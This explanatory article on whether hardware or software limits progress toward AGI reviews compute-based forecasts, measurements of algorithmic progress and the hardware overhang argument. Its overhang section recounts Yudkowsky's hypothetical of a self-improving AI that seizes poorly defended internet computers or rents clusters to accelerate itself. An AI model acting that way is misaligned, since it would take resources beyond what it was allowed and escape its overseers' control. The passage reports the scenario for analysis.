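# Hardware or software as the main bottleneck to AGI, and whether a hardware overhang speeds takeoff

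## What the question means, and forecasts based on the brain's computing power

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Researchers have long disagreed about whether hardware or software is the main bottleneck to building it. A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits progress, so that more of the others helps little. Some researchers held that computers were too weak, and that capable programs would follow once the machines were fast enough. Others held that nobody knew how to write such a program, and that faster computers would not solve that problem.

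Compute is the amount of calculation used. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication, and measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second. Training compute is the calculation needed once, to create a model, and running compute is the calculation needed each time someone uses it. A brain's processing speed corresponds only to running compute, which caused problems for several of the forecasts below.

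Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and its speed may depend on whether hardware or ideas were the bottleneck. If hardware held AI back, the first AGI will probably strain the largest machines, and its successors will have to wait for more chips. If ideas held it back, chips will have kept getting cheaper while researchers searched, and whoever finds the missing idea can run many copies at once. An essay from the Foresight Institute describes this second case as the "secret sauce" of AI arriving when the processing power to run a human mind is already cheap, an "overhang" that then collapses.

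The oldest quantitative approach to this question is to estimate how much computing a brain does and when machines will do as much.

### Moravec and the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known estimate of this kind in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it fairly well and programmers had written robot-vision software that did similar work. The retina detects edges and movements in about a million patches of the image, about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or a billion, instructions a second, which is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which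 gave 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, for the whole brain.

The multiplication is correct, but the factor of 100,000 is much less certain. Moravec describes a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so at most 0.05 cubic centimetres, which makes a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres at least 30,000 times larger. In a later passage he compared weights instead and got 75,000. These differences hardly matter, but scaling by neuron count would lower the estimate a hundredfold, because he gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. He had scaled by neuron count in earlier work, and by his own account in *Robot Predictions Evolution* he got 10 trillion operations a second, a tenth of the 1998 figure.

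Moravec also checked the estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs use about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's speed was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or about a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. He may have been right, but nobody had measured the fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded about as plausible.

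The date came from prices. Moravec expected supercomputers to pass 100 million MIPS within a decade, but he doubted that anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when there were millions of people to hire. He asked instead when $1,000 would buy that much power, and answered: in the 2020s. This holds up as arithmetic. A $1,600 laptop that he mentions in *Rise of the Robots* managed a little over 500 MIPS in 1999, which leaves a factor of nearly 200,000, or between 17 and 18 doublings. At one doubling a year they would finish around 2017, at one every eighteen months around 2025, and at one every two years around 2034. (In the same article he expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence only by 2050, so he did not treat the hardware date as the date of AGI.)

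Moravec relied on history to argue that hardware was what AI lacked, since nothing above shows this. Between 1960 and 1990 general computer power grew 100,000-fold, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS because budgets shrank and laboratories bought cheaper machines for more people. After 1990 the power available to a typical AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. During those years programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer cars across the country. This is a good argument, but methods also changed in the same period. Moravec himself describes how, at around 100 MIPS, programs that learned letters from examples replaced hand-written detectors for parts of letters. He thought the new methods resulted from the new machines. Someone who thinks ideas are the bottleneck could instead say that machines had finally become fast enough to run an idea that needed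 only modest hardware.

### Kurzweil, and the complexity brake

The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil built a similar estimate into a general theory of technology. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) he assumed that computing power V is proportional to knowledge W of how to build computers, V = aW, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, dW/dt = bV. Together, these assumptions give exponential growth at the rate ab. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises. Kurzweil found a rising growth rate in 49 machines from across the twentieth century, with speed for a given price doubling every three years before 1950 and every year by 2001.

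He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He got this by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023. The uncertainty did not bother him, because on an exponential curve an error of a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten) moves the date by only a few years.

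Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain, which researchers would scan in increasing detail, eventually with robots the size of blood cells. His best-known date for human-level machine intelligence is 2029. A list of his forecasts in the trade paper Computerwoche gives 2020 for a $1,000 computer doing 10¹⁶ calculations a second and 2030 for machines that match human intelligence, so he allowed about a decade for the software to catch up.

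Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves thought a decade was far too short. Kurzweil had predicted that the "singularity", his name for the point at which technical change becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow, would come in 2045. In *The Singularity Isn’t Near* (October 2011), they argued that this timeline would require a massive acceleration in the science of the brain. AI Impacts, in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, breaks the argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. The software has to come from a detailed understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Duplication needs understanding too, because a scan of the brain's parts does not show how they behave. Understanding comes through irregular discoveries rather than growing exponentially, and each level that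 scientists work out reveals a more complicated one beneath it, which Allen and Greaves called the complexity brake. In Kurzweil's equations, this means that b shrinks as W grows.

The weak point in Allen and Greaves's argument is the inference from "slow" to "not by 2045". As AI Impacts points out, they described progress only qualitatively, and it is hard to tell from such descriptions whether a field will reach a given point by a given year.

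*Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read Kurzweil's 2005 book and had cited only the 2001 essay. It also argued that the brain's design cannot be as intricate as its wiring, because the genome is too small to specify the wiring. Moravec had made the same point in 1998, arguing that a few billion bits of genome cannot lay out 100 billion neurons one by one, so the brain must consist largely of regular structures that learning then shapes. This argument limits how complicated the design can be but gives no estimate of how long it will take to find.

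Developers took the route that Allen and Greaves had listed last, training large neural networks on text without a detailed science of the brain or much understanding of how the trained networks work. The complexity brake may well be real for neuroscience, but it mattered less than Allen and Greaves expected, because developers could train networks without that understanding. Kurzweil deserves some credit for mentioning neural networks and computers that would read all the world's literature, though he thought reverse-engineering the brain was the more compelling prospect.

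### From running compute to training compute

In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith compared several ways of estimating how much computing the brain does, and most of his figures fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates both fall within the main range. The top of that range is ten thousand times the bottom, or about 13 doublings, which would take about 13 years if computing power doubled every year and 27 if it doubled every two years.

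Much of the spread in estimates comes from how much detail of the brain's workings they include. Moravec's estimate is equivalent to 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, enough to reproduce what clusters of neurons achieve but not to simulate the neurons themselves. John Stevens, in a 1985 magazine article quoted in an online discussion also titled *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that a Cray supercomputer would need at least several minutes to simulate a hundredth of a second in the life of one retinal cell. At the speeds of those machines, that is about a billion times as much computation as Moravec allows per neuron.

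A larger omission was training. Moravec imagined it happening separately from use, on factory computers with perhaps 1,000 times a robot's power, which would process the training data and copy the results into cheap machines. But his date depended only on the cheap machines. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, focused on training in her 2020 report, Biological Anchors. She asked when some project could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

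The blogger Scott Alexander explains her method in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Cotra began with the brain's running compute and estimated what it would take to train a neural network that does as much calculation. In outline:

training compute ≈ running compute per second × seconds of activity per training example × number of examples

Suppose a brain-sized network performs 10¹⁶ operations a second and needs 10¹³ examples. If it can learn from each example in one second, training takes at least 10²⁹ operations, a million times what GPT-3 needed in 2020. If each example takes an hour, because the results of using the skill only appear after an hour, training takes 3,600 times as many operations. Cotra did not know which case applied, so she took a weighted average of several, along with other estimates, such as one based on all the computation nervous systems did during evolution.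 She then projected how fast spending would grow, how fast chips would get cheaper and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. From these projections, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, argued in 2021 that this repeated Moravec's mistake with a different biological quantity. On his account, the arrival of AGI depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware AGI requires at a given level of knowledge. The requirement falls as knowledge grows, and AGI arrives when the available hardware is enough to meet it. Forecasters can graph only the available hardware, so they cannot predict when that will happen.

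Yudkowsky argued that the brain's computing power can't be used to estimate how much compute AGI will need, even at a single point in time. He compared compute to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argued that they use computation differently too. He also doubted that adjusting for steady algorithmic progress could fix the model. If compute requirements halve every two or three years, the methods of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the program that beat a top professional in 2016. He found that absurd, since in 2006 researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep.

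Cotra's defenders at Open Philanthropy replied that Yudkowsky had mistaken a bound for a prediction. Her report describes one expensive route to transformative AI. They argued that by the time somebody can afford that route, somebody will have taken it or found a cheaper one, so the estimate is a soft upper limit on the date, and new paradigms can only bring the date forward. Cotra had written much the same, but she treated her median as a central guess because other considerations pointed to later dates. Yudkowsky answered that the limit holds only if the expensive route works. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would level off not far beyond GPT-3.

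So the disagreement came down to an empirical matter: would more compute, fed into roughly the existing methods, keep buying more capability?

### The forecasts against the record

Alexander revisited the dispute in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He judged that scaling had mostly held and that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected had occurred. The closest thing to one was the arrival, around 2024, of models that compute for longer before they answer. He took measurements from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to show that AI systems could by then do most tasks that take people seconds, were progressing through those that take hours, and had almost reached those that take a day.

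Moravec's hardware forecast was fairly accurate. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, on sale from 2022 for about $1,600, performs about 80 trillion ordinary floating-point operations a second. That is close to his 100 trillion instructions, although instructions and floating-point operations are not quite the same. Kurzweil's forecast of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second for $1,000 by 2023 was too optimistic. But the most capable AI came from giant data centres rather than $1,000 machines, and they required the sort of spending that Moravec had ruled out. He had compared the cost of a supercomputer with one person's wages, even though his own point about copying implied that a single training run could supply any number of machines.

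Cotra's forecast went wrong in the other direction, by underestimating growth in effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software. Alexander's figures come from a 2025 review by John Crox that used data from the research group Epoch. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 update of her model, had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical compute contributed a factor of 3.6 (the same number by coincidence) and software a factor of 3.0. Cotra and Davidson had expected only 1.3 from software, which implies about 2.8 from physical compute. In orders of magnitude, software accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall and physical compute for one quarter.

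This also shows why the strange anchors, which drew much of the criticism, did little harm. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a thousandfold error in the compute AGI needs moves the date by about three years. An error in the growth rate affects every year of the forecast. A twelve-order-of-magnitude increase takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's date for AGI moved to 2030.

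Yudkowsky's record here is better than his doubts about scaling would suggest. He correctly predicted that knowledge would lower the compute requirement faster than Cotra's model allowed. He also said that nobody could graph the decline, which looks wrong so far, because the gain appeared as a fairly steady multiplier on compute, much as Cotra had modelled it.

Cotra based her figure for that multiplier mainly on a single study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. That is a gain of about 1.7-fold a year, well short of 3.0. Alexander attributes the gap to the task being easy, with little left to gain, while software improves faster on hard tasks at the frontier. Cotra then lowered the rate further, to 1.3, and said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that social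 pressure may have determined roughly what date would sound reasonable, in which case a higher figure for software would only have led her to adjust something else. Her lower figure is consistent with that explanation, but she gave reasons for it. Researchers had been optimising directly for the narrow benchmarks in her data, and nobody could yet optimise directly for transformative AI.

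## How much progress has come from compute and how much from ideas

Cotra's forecast was wrong mostly because software improved faster than she had assumed. Researchers still disagree about how fast software improves, and whether hardware or software has contributed more to recent AI progress depends on that rate.

Effective compute puts the contributions of compute and ideas on one scale. It is physical compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since some base year. Suppose a new training method matches a model from the base year with a third of the compute. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP using the new method then has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

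Physical compute and efficiency multiply, so researchers compare their contributions in logarithms. If physical compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 12-fold, and compute's share of the growth is log 4 / log 12, or 56%. If efficiency grows 10-fold instead, effective compute grows 40-fold and compute's share falls to log 4 / log 40, or 38%. So for the same growth in physical compute, either input can contribute more, depending on the rate of software progress, which is disputed.

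### Estimates of software progress

Most later work starts from a study of language models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using tests of how well each one predicted text from Wikipedia and from an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They began with a scaling law, an empirical formula for a model's loss L, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text:

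L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that each parameter and each token became more useful by a fixed percentage every year, and estimated the percentages that best fit the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two yearly gains multiply to give the yearly gain in effective compute. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold gain per year.

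In its summary of the study, Epoch AI credits 60 to 95% of the improvement to more compute and training data, and 5 to 40% to new algorithms. The ranges are wide partly because developers enlarged their models and improved their algorithms in the same years, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, reviewed the later estimates for Epoch AI in 2026. With error bars included, those estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though he admits it might change from day to day. If physical compute grows 4-fold a year, compute's share of progress would be 67% at the low end of that interval and 26% at the high end.

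Ho's guess is higher than the 2024 figure partly because it covers post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant or problem-solver. But a model that assumes steady yearly progress also assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time, which Ho says is clearly false. He cites Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for this could lower the growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

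A 10-fold yearly rate would also imply that DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, needed about a millionth of the compute to reach the same capability. Ho doubts that changes to the network's design and training algorithm could explain so large a gain, since the two models are fairly similar. He gives two other explanations: better data, and methods that work better at larger scale.

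He takes the argument about data from Beren Millidge. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. They now filter heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add synthetic text that other models write. They also spend billions of dollars a year on data. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, which can greatly reduce the compute needed to train it. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Some of what looks like software progress therefore comes from compute used earlier on another model.

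Ho isn't sure that better data can explain the whole gain, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. But capabilities improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by the effects of scale.

### Why one study gives compute 80 to 90%

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, which seems to contradict Ho's figure. They related the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, to each model's training compute, release period and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Over that period, the compute used to train the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold, while software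 progress shared across the industry was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 81% of the combined gain.

This result comes from the 5,000-fold increase in compute, which depends on which models are compared. The best early model in the sample is Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best late one is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. But OpenAI had released GPT-4, a larger and stronger model, before Llama 2 appeared, so the sample starts some way behind the frontier. If compute had grown 4-fold a year for two years, or 16-fold in total, and software had still contributed a 7.5-fold gain, compute would have accounted for 58% of the progress. Mertens and colleagues also calculated compute from model size and training data, which omits the compute used in post-training.

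Their results below the frontier look much more like Ho's. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on the exam fell 50-fold. Developers also differed greatly in efficiency, with Microsoft about 60 times as efficient as small developers. Microsoft's Phi models are one of Millidge's main examples of the value of synthetic data. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic describes matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about a fiftieth of the compute.

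Compute can explain most of the difference between one record-setting model and the next, even as better software rapidly reduces the compute needed to match last year's capabilities. A developer that wants the best model uses both the better software and a bigger computer.

### Ideas that needed more compute to pay off

The estimates above mostly assume that a better algorithm gives the same multiplier at any scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested this by training small models with old and new methods.

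Most of the newer methods gave small gains. The most important comparison was between two network designs. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. The Transformer, which replaced it, lets the network compare all the tokens in a passage directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and plotted loss against compute. The Transformer's loss fell more steeply, so its advantage widened as the models grew. In the figures that Ho's review reports, the modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. (A revised version of the paper gives gaps of 7.9 and 29 times, measured at two fixed levels of loss.)

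This is a scale-dependent innovation, a method whose efficiency gain grows with training compute. Between the two points in Ho's review, compute rises 30-fold and the gain rises about 4.1-fold, so the gain grows roughly as compute to the power 0.42. Extending that power law to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of about 14,000-fold. Ho extends the fitted curves instead and reports a gain of over 20,000-fold, close to the 22,000-fold improvement that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023.

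The 20,000-fold figure relies on a very long extrapolation, though, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, a millionth of the scale at which the figure applies. If the exponent were a quarter smaller (0.31 instead of 0.42), the two-point estimate would drop from 14,000 to about 2,800. The revised paper's total is 3,360, at the somewhat lower compute of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. LSTMs might also scale better than they did in these experiments, since developers haven't spent years tuning large ones as they have with Transformers.

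Of the revised total, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, "Chinchilla" scaling (a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data) for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, make up 88% of the gain in logarithms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the innovations together might give only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that a decade of Moore's law would bring.

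The Transformer became valuable because compute grew, which makes it hard to divide the credit between ideas and hardware. It would have been of little use on the computers of 2012, while LSTMs would have wasted most of the power of the computers of 2023. Yet the usual method credits the whole gain to software, and would show continued "software progress" even if researchers had stopped inventing things in 2017 and only bought more chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses how this affects whether AI could improve itself quickly on a fixed stock of chips.

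Compute also helps researchers find out which ideas are good. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. A laboratory with few chips might also discard a method that would have worked well on a larger machine.

### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders mostly had to infer the contributions of compute and ideas from public models and small experiments. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a model's loss after its first stage of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that developers should use pretraining loss to compare models and agree on safety standards.

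Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that a model's loss on a text is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

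*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, discusses the losses of 13 models on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which OpenAI had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years.

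*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes how loss falls as a power law in compute, so each doubling of compute removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss. If compute grows at a steady rate, the yearly improvement should shrink. A sudden steepening instead suggests that OpenAI used compute much faster than before, found better methods, or both. The chart can't show which, because it plots loss against date. Raschka would have liked to see it plotted against training FLOP.

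In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offered a fairly mundane explanation for the jump. gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used the spare compute that had built up. On this account, the jump reflects delayed progress more than a new rate of discovery. gw presented this as the hypothesis to beat, without claiming to be certain.

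The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape might be an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports his concern and doubts that he is right, but notes that OpenAI says the test sample is small. The post also asks whether OpenAI corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. GPT-4o used a larger vocabulary than GPT-4, which tends to make each token longer and harder to predict. Without a correction, the chart would understate progress between those two models and make the early years look too flat. That could exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but it wouldn't produce the later drop unless OpenAI had changed the vocabulary again.

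Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, and it has also fallen over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's data but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

The omission is large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) recounts that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Loss also barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable.

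Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the progress that pretraining loss doesn't capture, using reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of downloadable reasoning models. If OpenAI's models behave similarly, about half of their recent progress does not show up in their pretraining loss.

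The 2026 break in loss also does not appear in two broader measures of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from METR researchers to explain this, that models differ in how well they use extra output.

### Does AGI need new ideas?

None of these measurements shows whether existing methods will lead to AGI. The best-known argument for relying on compute is Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, observed that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, and that general methods based on search and learning had overtaken those programs as computers got faster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had reached a similar view in 2017, which he called the "Big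 Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He thought clever techniques mattered much less than a few inputs, including compute, plenty of good and varied data, and a training objective that keeps working at scale.

Neither Amodei's view nor Sutton's implies that hardware is the only bottleneck. Amodei's list includes data quality and the training objective, which count as software here. Sutton was arguing about which kinds of methods stay useful over time. In a 2025 interview, he doubted that language models were the right kind, because they learn by imitating people instead of from their own experience.

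François Chollet, an AI researcher and long-standing critic of scaling, argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. A developer can give a system skill at a particular task by using enough data, so high scores on familiar tasks are weak evidence of intelligence. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that predicting text will not produce human-level AI and that machines need to learn models of the physical world that let them foresee the results of their actions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that the "age of scaling" had lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that AI was returning to an "age of research", though with much bigger computers. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people do.

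In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But the question did not define "current approaches", so respondents might or might not have counted reasoning models, which were then only a few months old.

Chollet designed his ARC-AGI test to resist memorisation, so it is a good check on the critics' case. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that o3 scored 3% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the tests, recorded 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A third version, made of unfamiliar games without instructions, appeared in March 2026,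 when leading models scored under 1%. By November, Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

The expectation that systems built on language models would stall on these puzzles was wrong, but it is harder to say whether their success came from a new idea. OpenAI's reasoning models learned through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. When an early version of o3 did well on the first ARC-AGI test in December 2024, Chollet took this as support for his view, arguing that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to the same score. GPT-4o and o3 have similar pretraining losses, which supports his view. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute.

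But reasoning also uses a great deal of compute. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes it as a way to get better performance by using more compute when running a model. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on most of its measures when reasoning models arrived. But reinforcement learning, the compute used to run models, and written-out reasoning all increased within the same few months, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. Ho adds that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

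Like the Transformer, reasoning training therefore seems to be an idea that became valuable once there was enough compute to use it. Chollet was right that larger pretraining runs alone were not enough. Still, the new method built on pretrained language models, whereas LeCun had expected something to replace them.

In its review of 2025, however, ARC Prize argued that reasoning systems do well where the underlying model already has the relevant knowledge and a program can check the answers, and that learning efficiently still needs new ideas. It also noticed Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think using the puzzles' colour codes when they weren't in the prompt, which suggests that similar puzzles were in its training data. This objection is weaker for the third version, whose games are unfamiliar, although the gap between 70.3% and 100% shows that a setup made by people still helped. LeCun's claim is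 about the physical world, which grid puzzles and simple games don't test very well.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. In response to OpenAI's chart, Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss, which applies to both optimists and critics.

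## The hardware overhang argument and its premises

The Transformer and reasoning training both became valuable at about the time developers could afford the compute to use them. The hardware overhang argument concerns a different case, where an idea arrives long after the hardware it needs. In *Hardware overhang*, AI Impacts defines an overhang as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. Many powerful systems would then soon follow the first. If the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while.

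People use "hardware overhang" to mean two different things. In the first, a developer with a finished model has enough spare chips to run many copies of it, which could take only days to arrange. In the second, developers have enough spare chips to train a much larger model than any before it, which takes months and has a less certain result. The original argument was about running copies, while most arguments about pausing AI are about training.

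### From Yudkowsky to Bostrom

Yudkowsky gave an early version of the argument in *Hard takeoff* (2008), an essay from his debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would improve. He imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. The AI then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet or rents a bigger cluster. Yudkowsky supposed that 10,000 times the computing power might make its self-improvement only 10 times as fast. That would still cut the fifty years to five, and each later improvement would also apply to all the new hardware. He compared this to piling up uranium, where a chain reaction that dies out in a small pile can sustain itself in a larger one.

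He also described an overhang in speed. Processors ran at about 2 billion cycles a second, while neurons fire perhaps 100 times a second, so he expected the right software to think far faster than people on machines that already existed. He was right that software would be faster, but language models write perhaps tens or hundreds of times as fast as people, far below the 20-million-fold ratio between those two figures, because each word takes a long series of calculations through a large network.

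Hanson doubted that one project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. He also thought intelligence depended more on accumulated knowledge than on a few insights about design. If he was right, spare chips would help little until somebody had gathered that knowledge. This objection is weaker now that developers have trained models on much of the internet.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, connected the overhang to the date of AGI. They started from forecasts like Moravec's, in which cheap brain-scale hardware brings human-level software within a couple of decades. According to Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), they doubted this because hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement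 in AI. They suspected that the delay came from sequential steps, such as rare insights and experiments that must finish before researchers can plan the next ones. Having ten times as many people probably wouldn't compress ten years of such work into one.

If software is easy, the first AGI arrives early and needs roughly the largest machine its developers can afford. Little hardware is left for extra copies, so at first AI can improve only as fast as the hardware supply grows. If software is hard, hardware keeps improving past the level AGI needs, and the first AGI can immediately run very fast or in many copies. Sandberg concluded that it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth takeoff. He considered slowing Moore's law as a precaution, though he doubted that anyone would want to.

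In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom fitted the overhang into a general formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. An overhang lowers recalcitrance for a time, because developers can improve the system just by giving it more of the chips that already exist.

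Taken together, these versions rely on four premises:

1. The software for AGI arrives after enough hardware to run many copies of it already exists.
2. The developers can quickly divert that hardware to AGI.
3. More copies, or faster ones, make AI improve faster.
4. Weaker AI systems have not already put the hardware to similar use.

If all four hold, AI should improve much faster soon after the first AGI than it did before.

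### How many copies the training hardware can run

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The hardware then delivers about 1.16 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. If a copy of the model needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is Carlsmith's estimate for a brain, the number of copies is

1.16 × 10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ ≈ 116,000

These copies don't sleep, so they would work as many hours as about 490,000 people with 40-hour weeks. There might be fewer copies in practice, since chips tend to run less efficiently when generating text than when training. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* gives a similar example, in which the training hardware can run 40 million forward passes a second. A forward pass is one run through the network and produces one token, so the hardware could run 400,000 copies at 100 tokens a second each.

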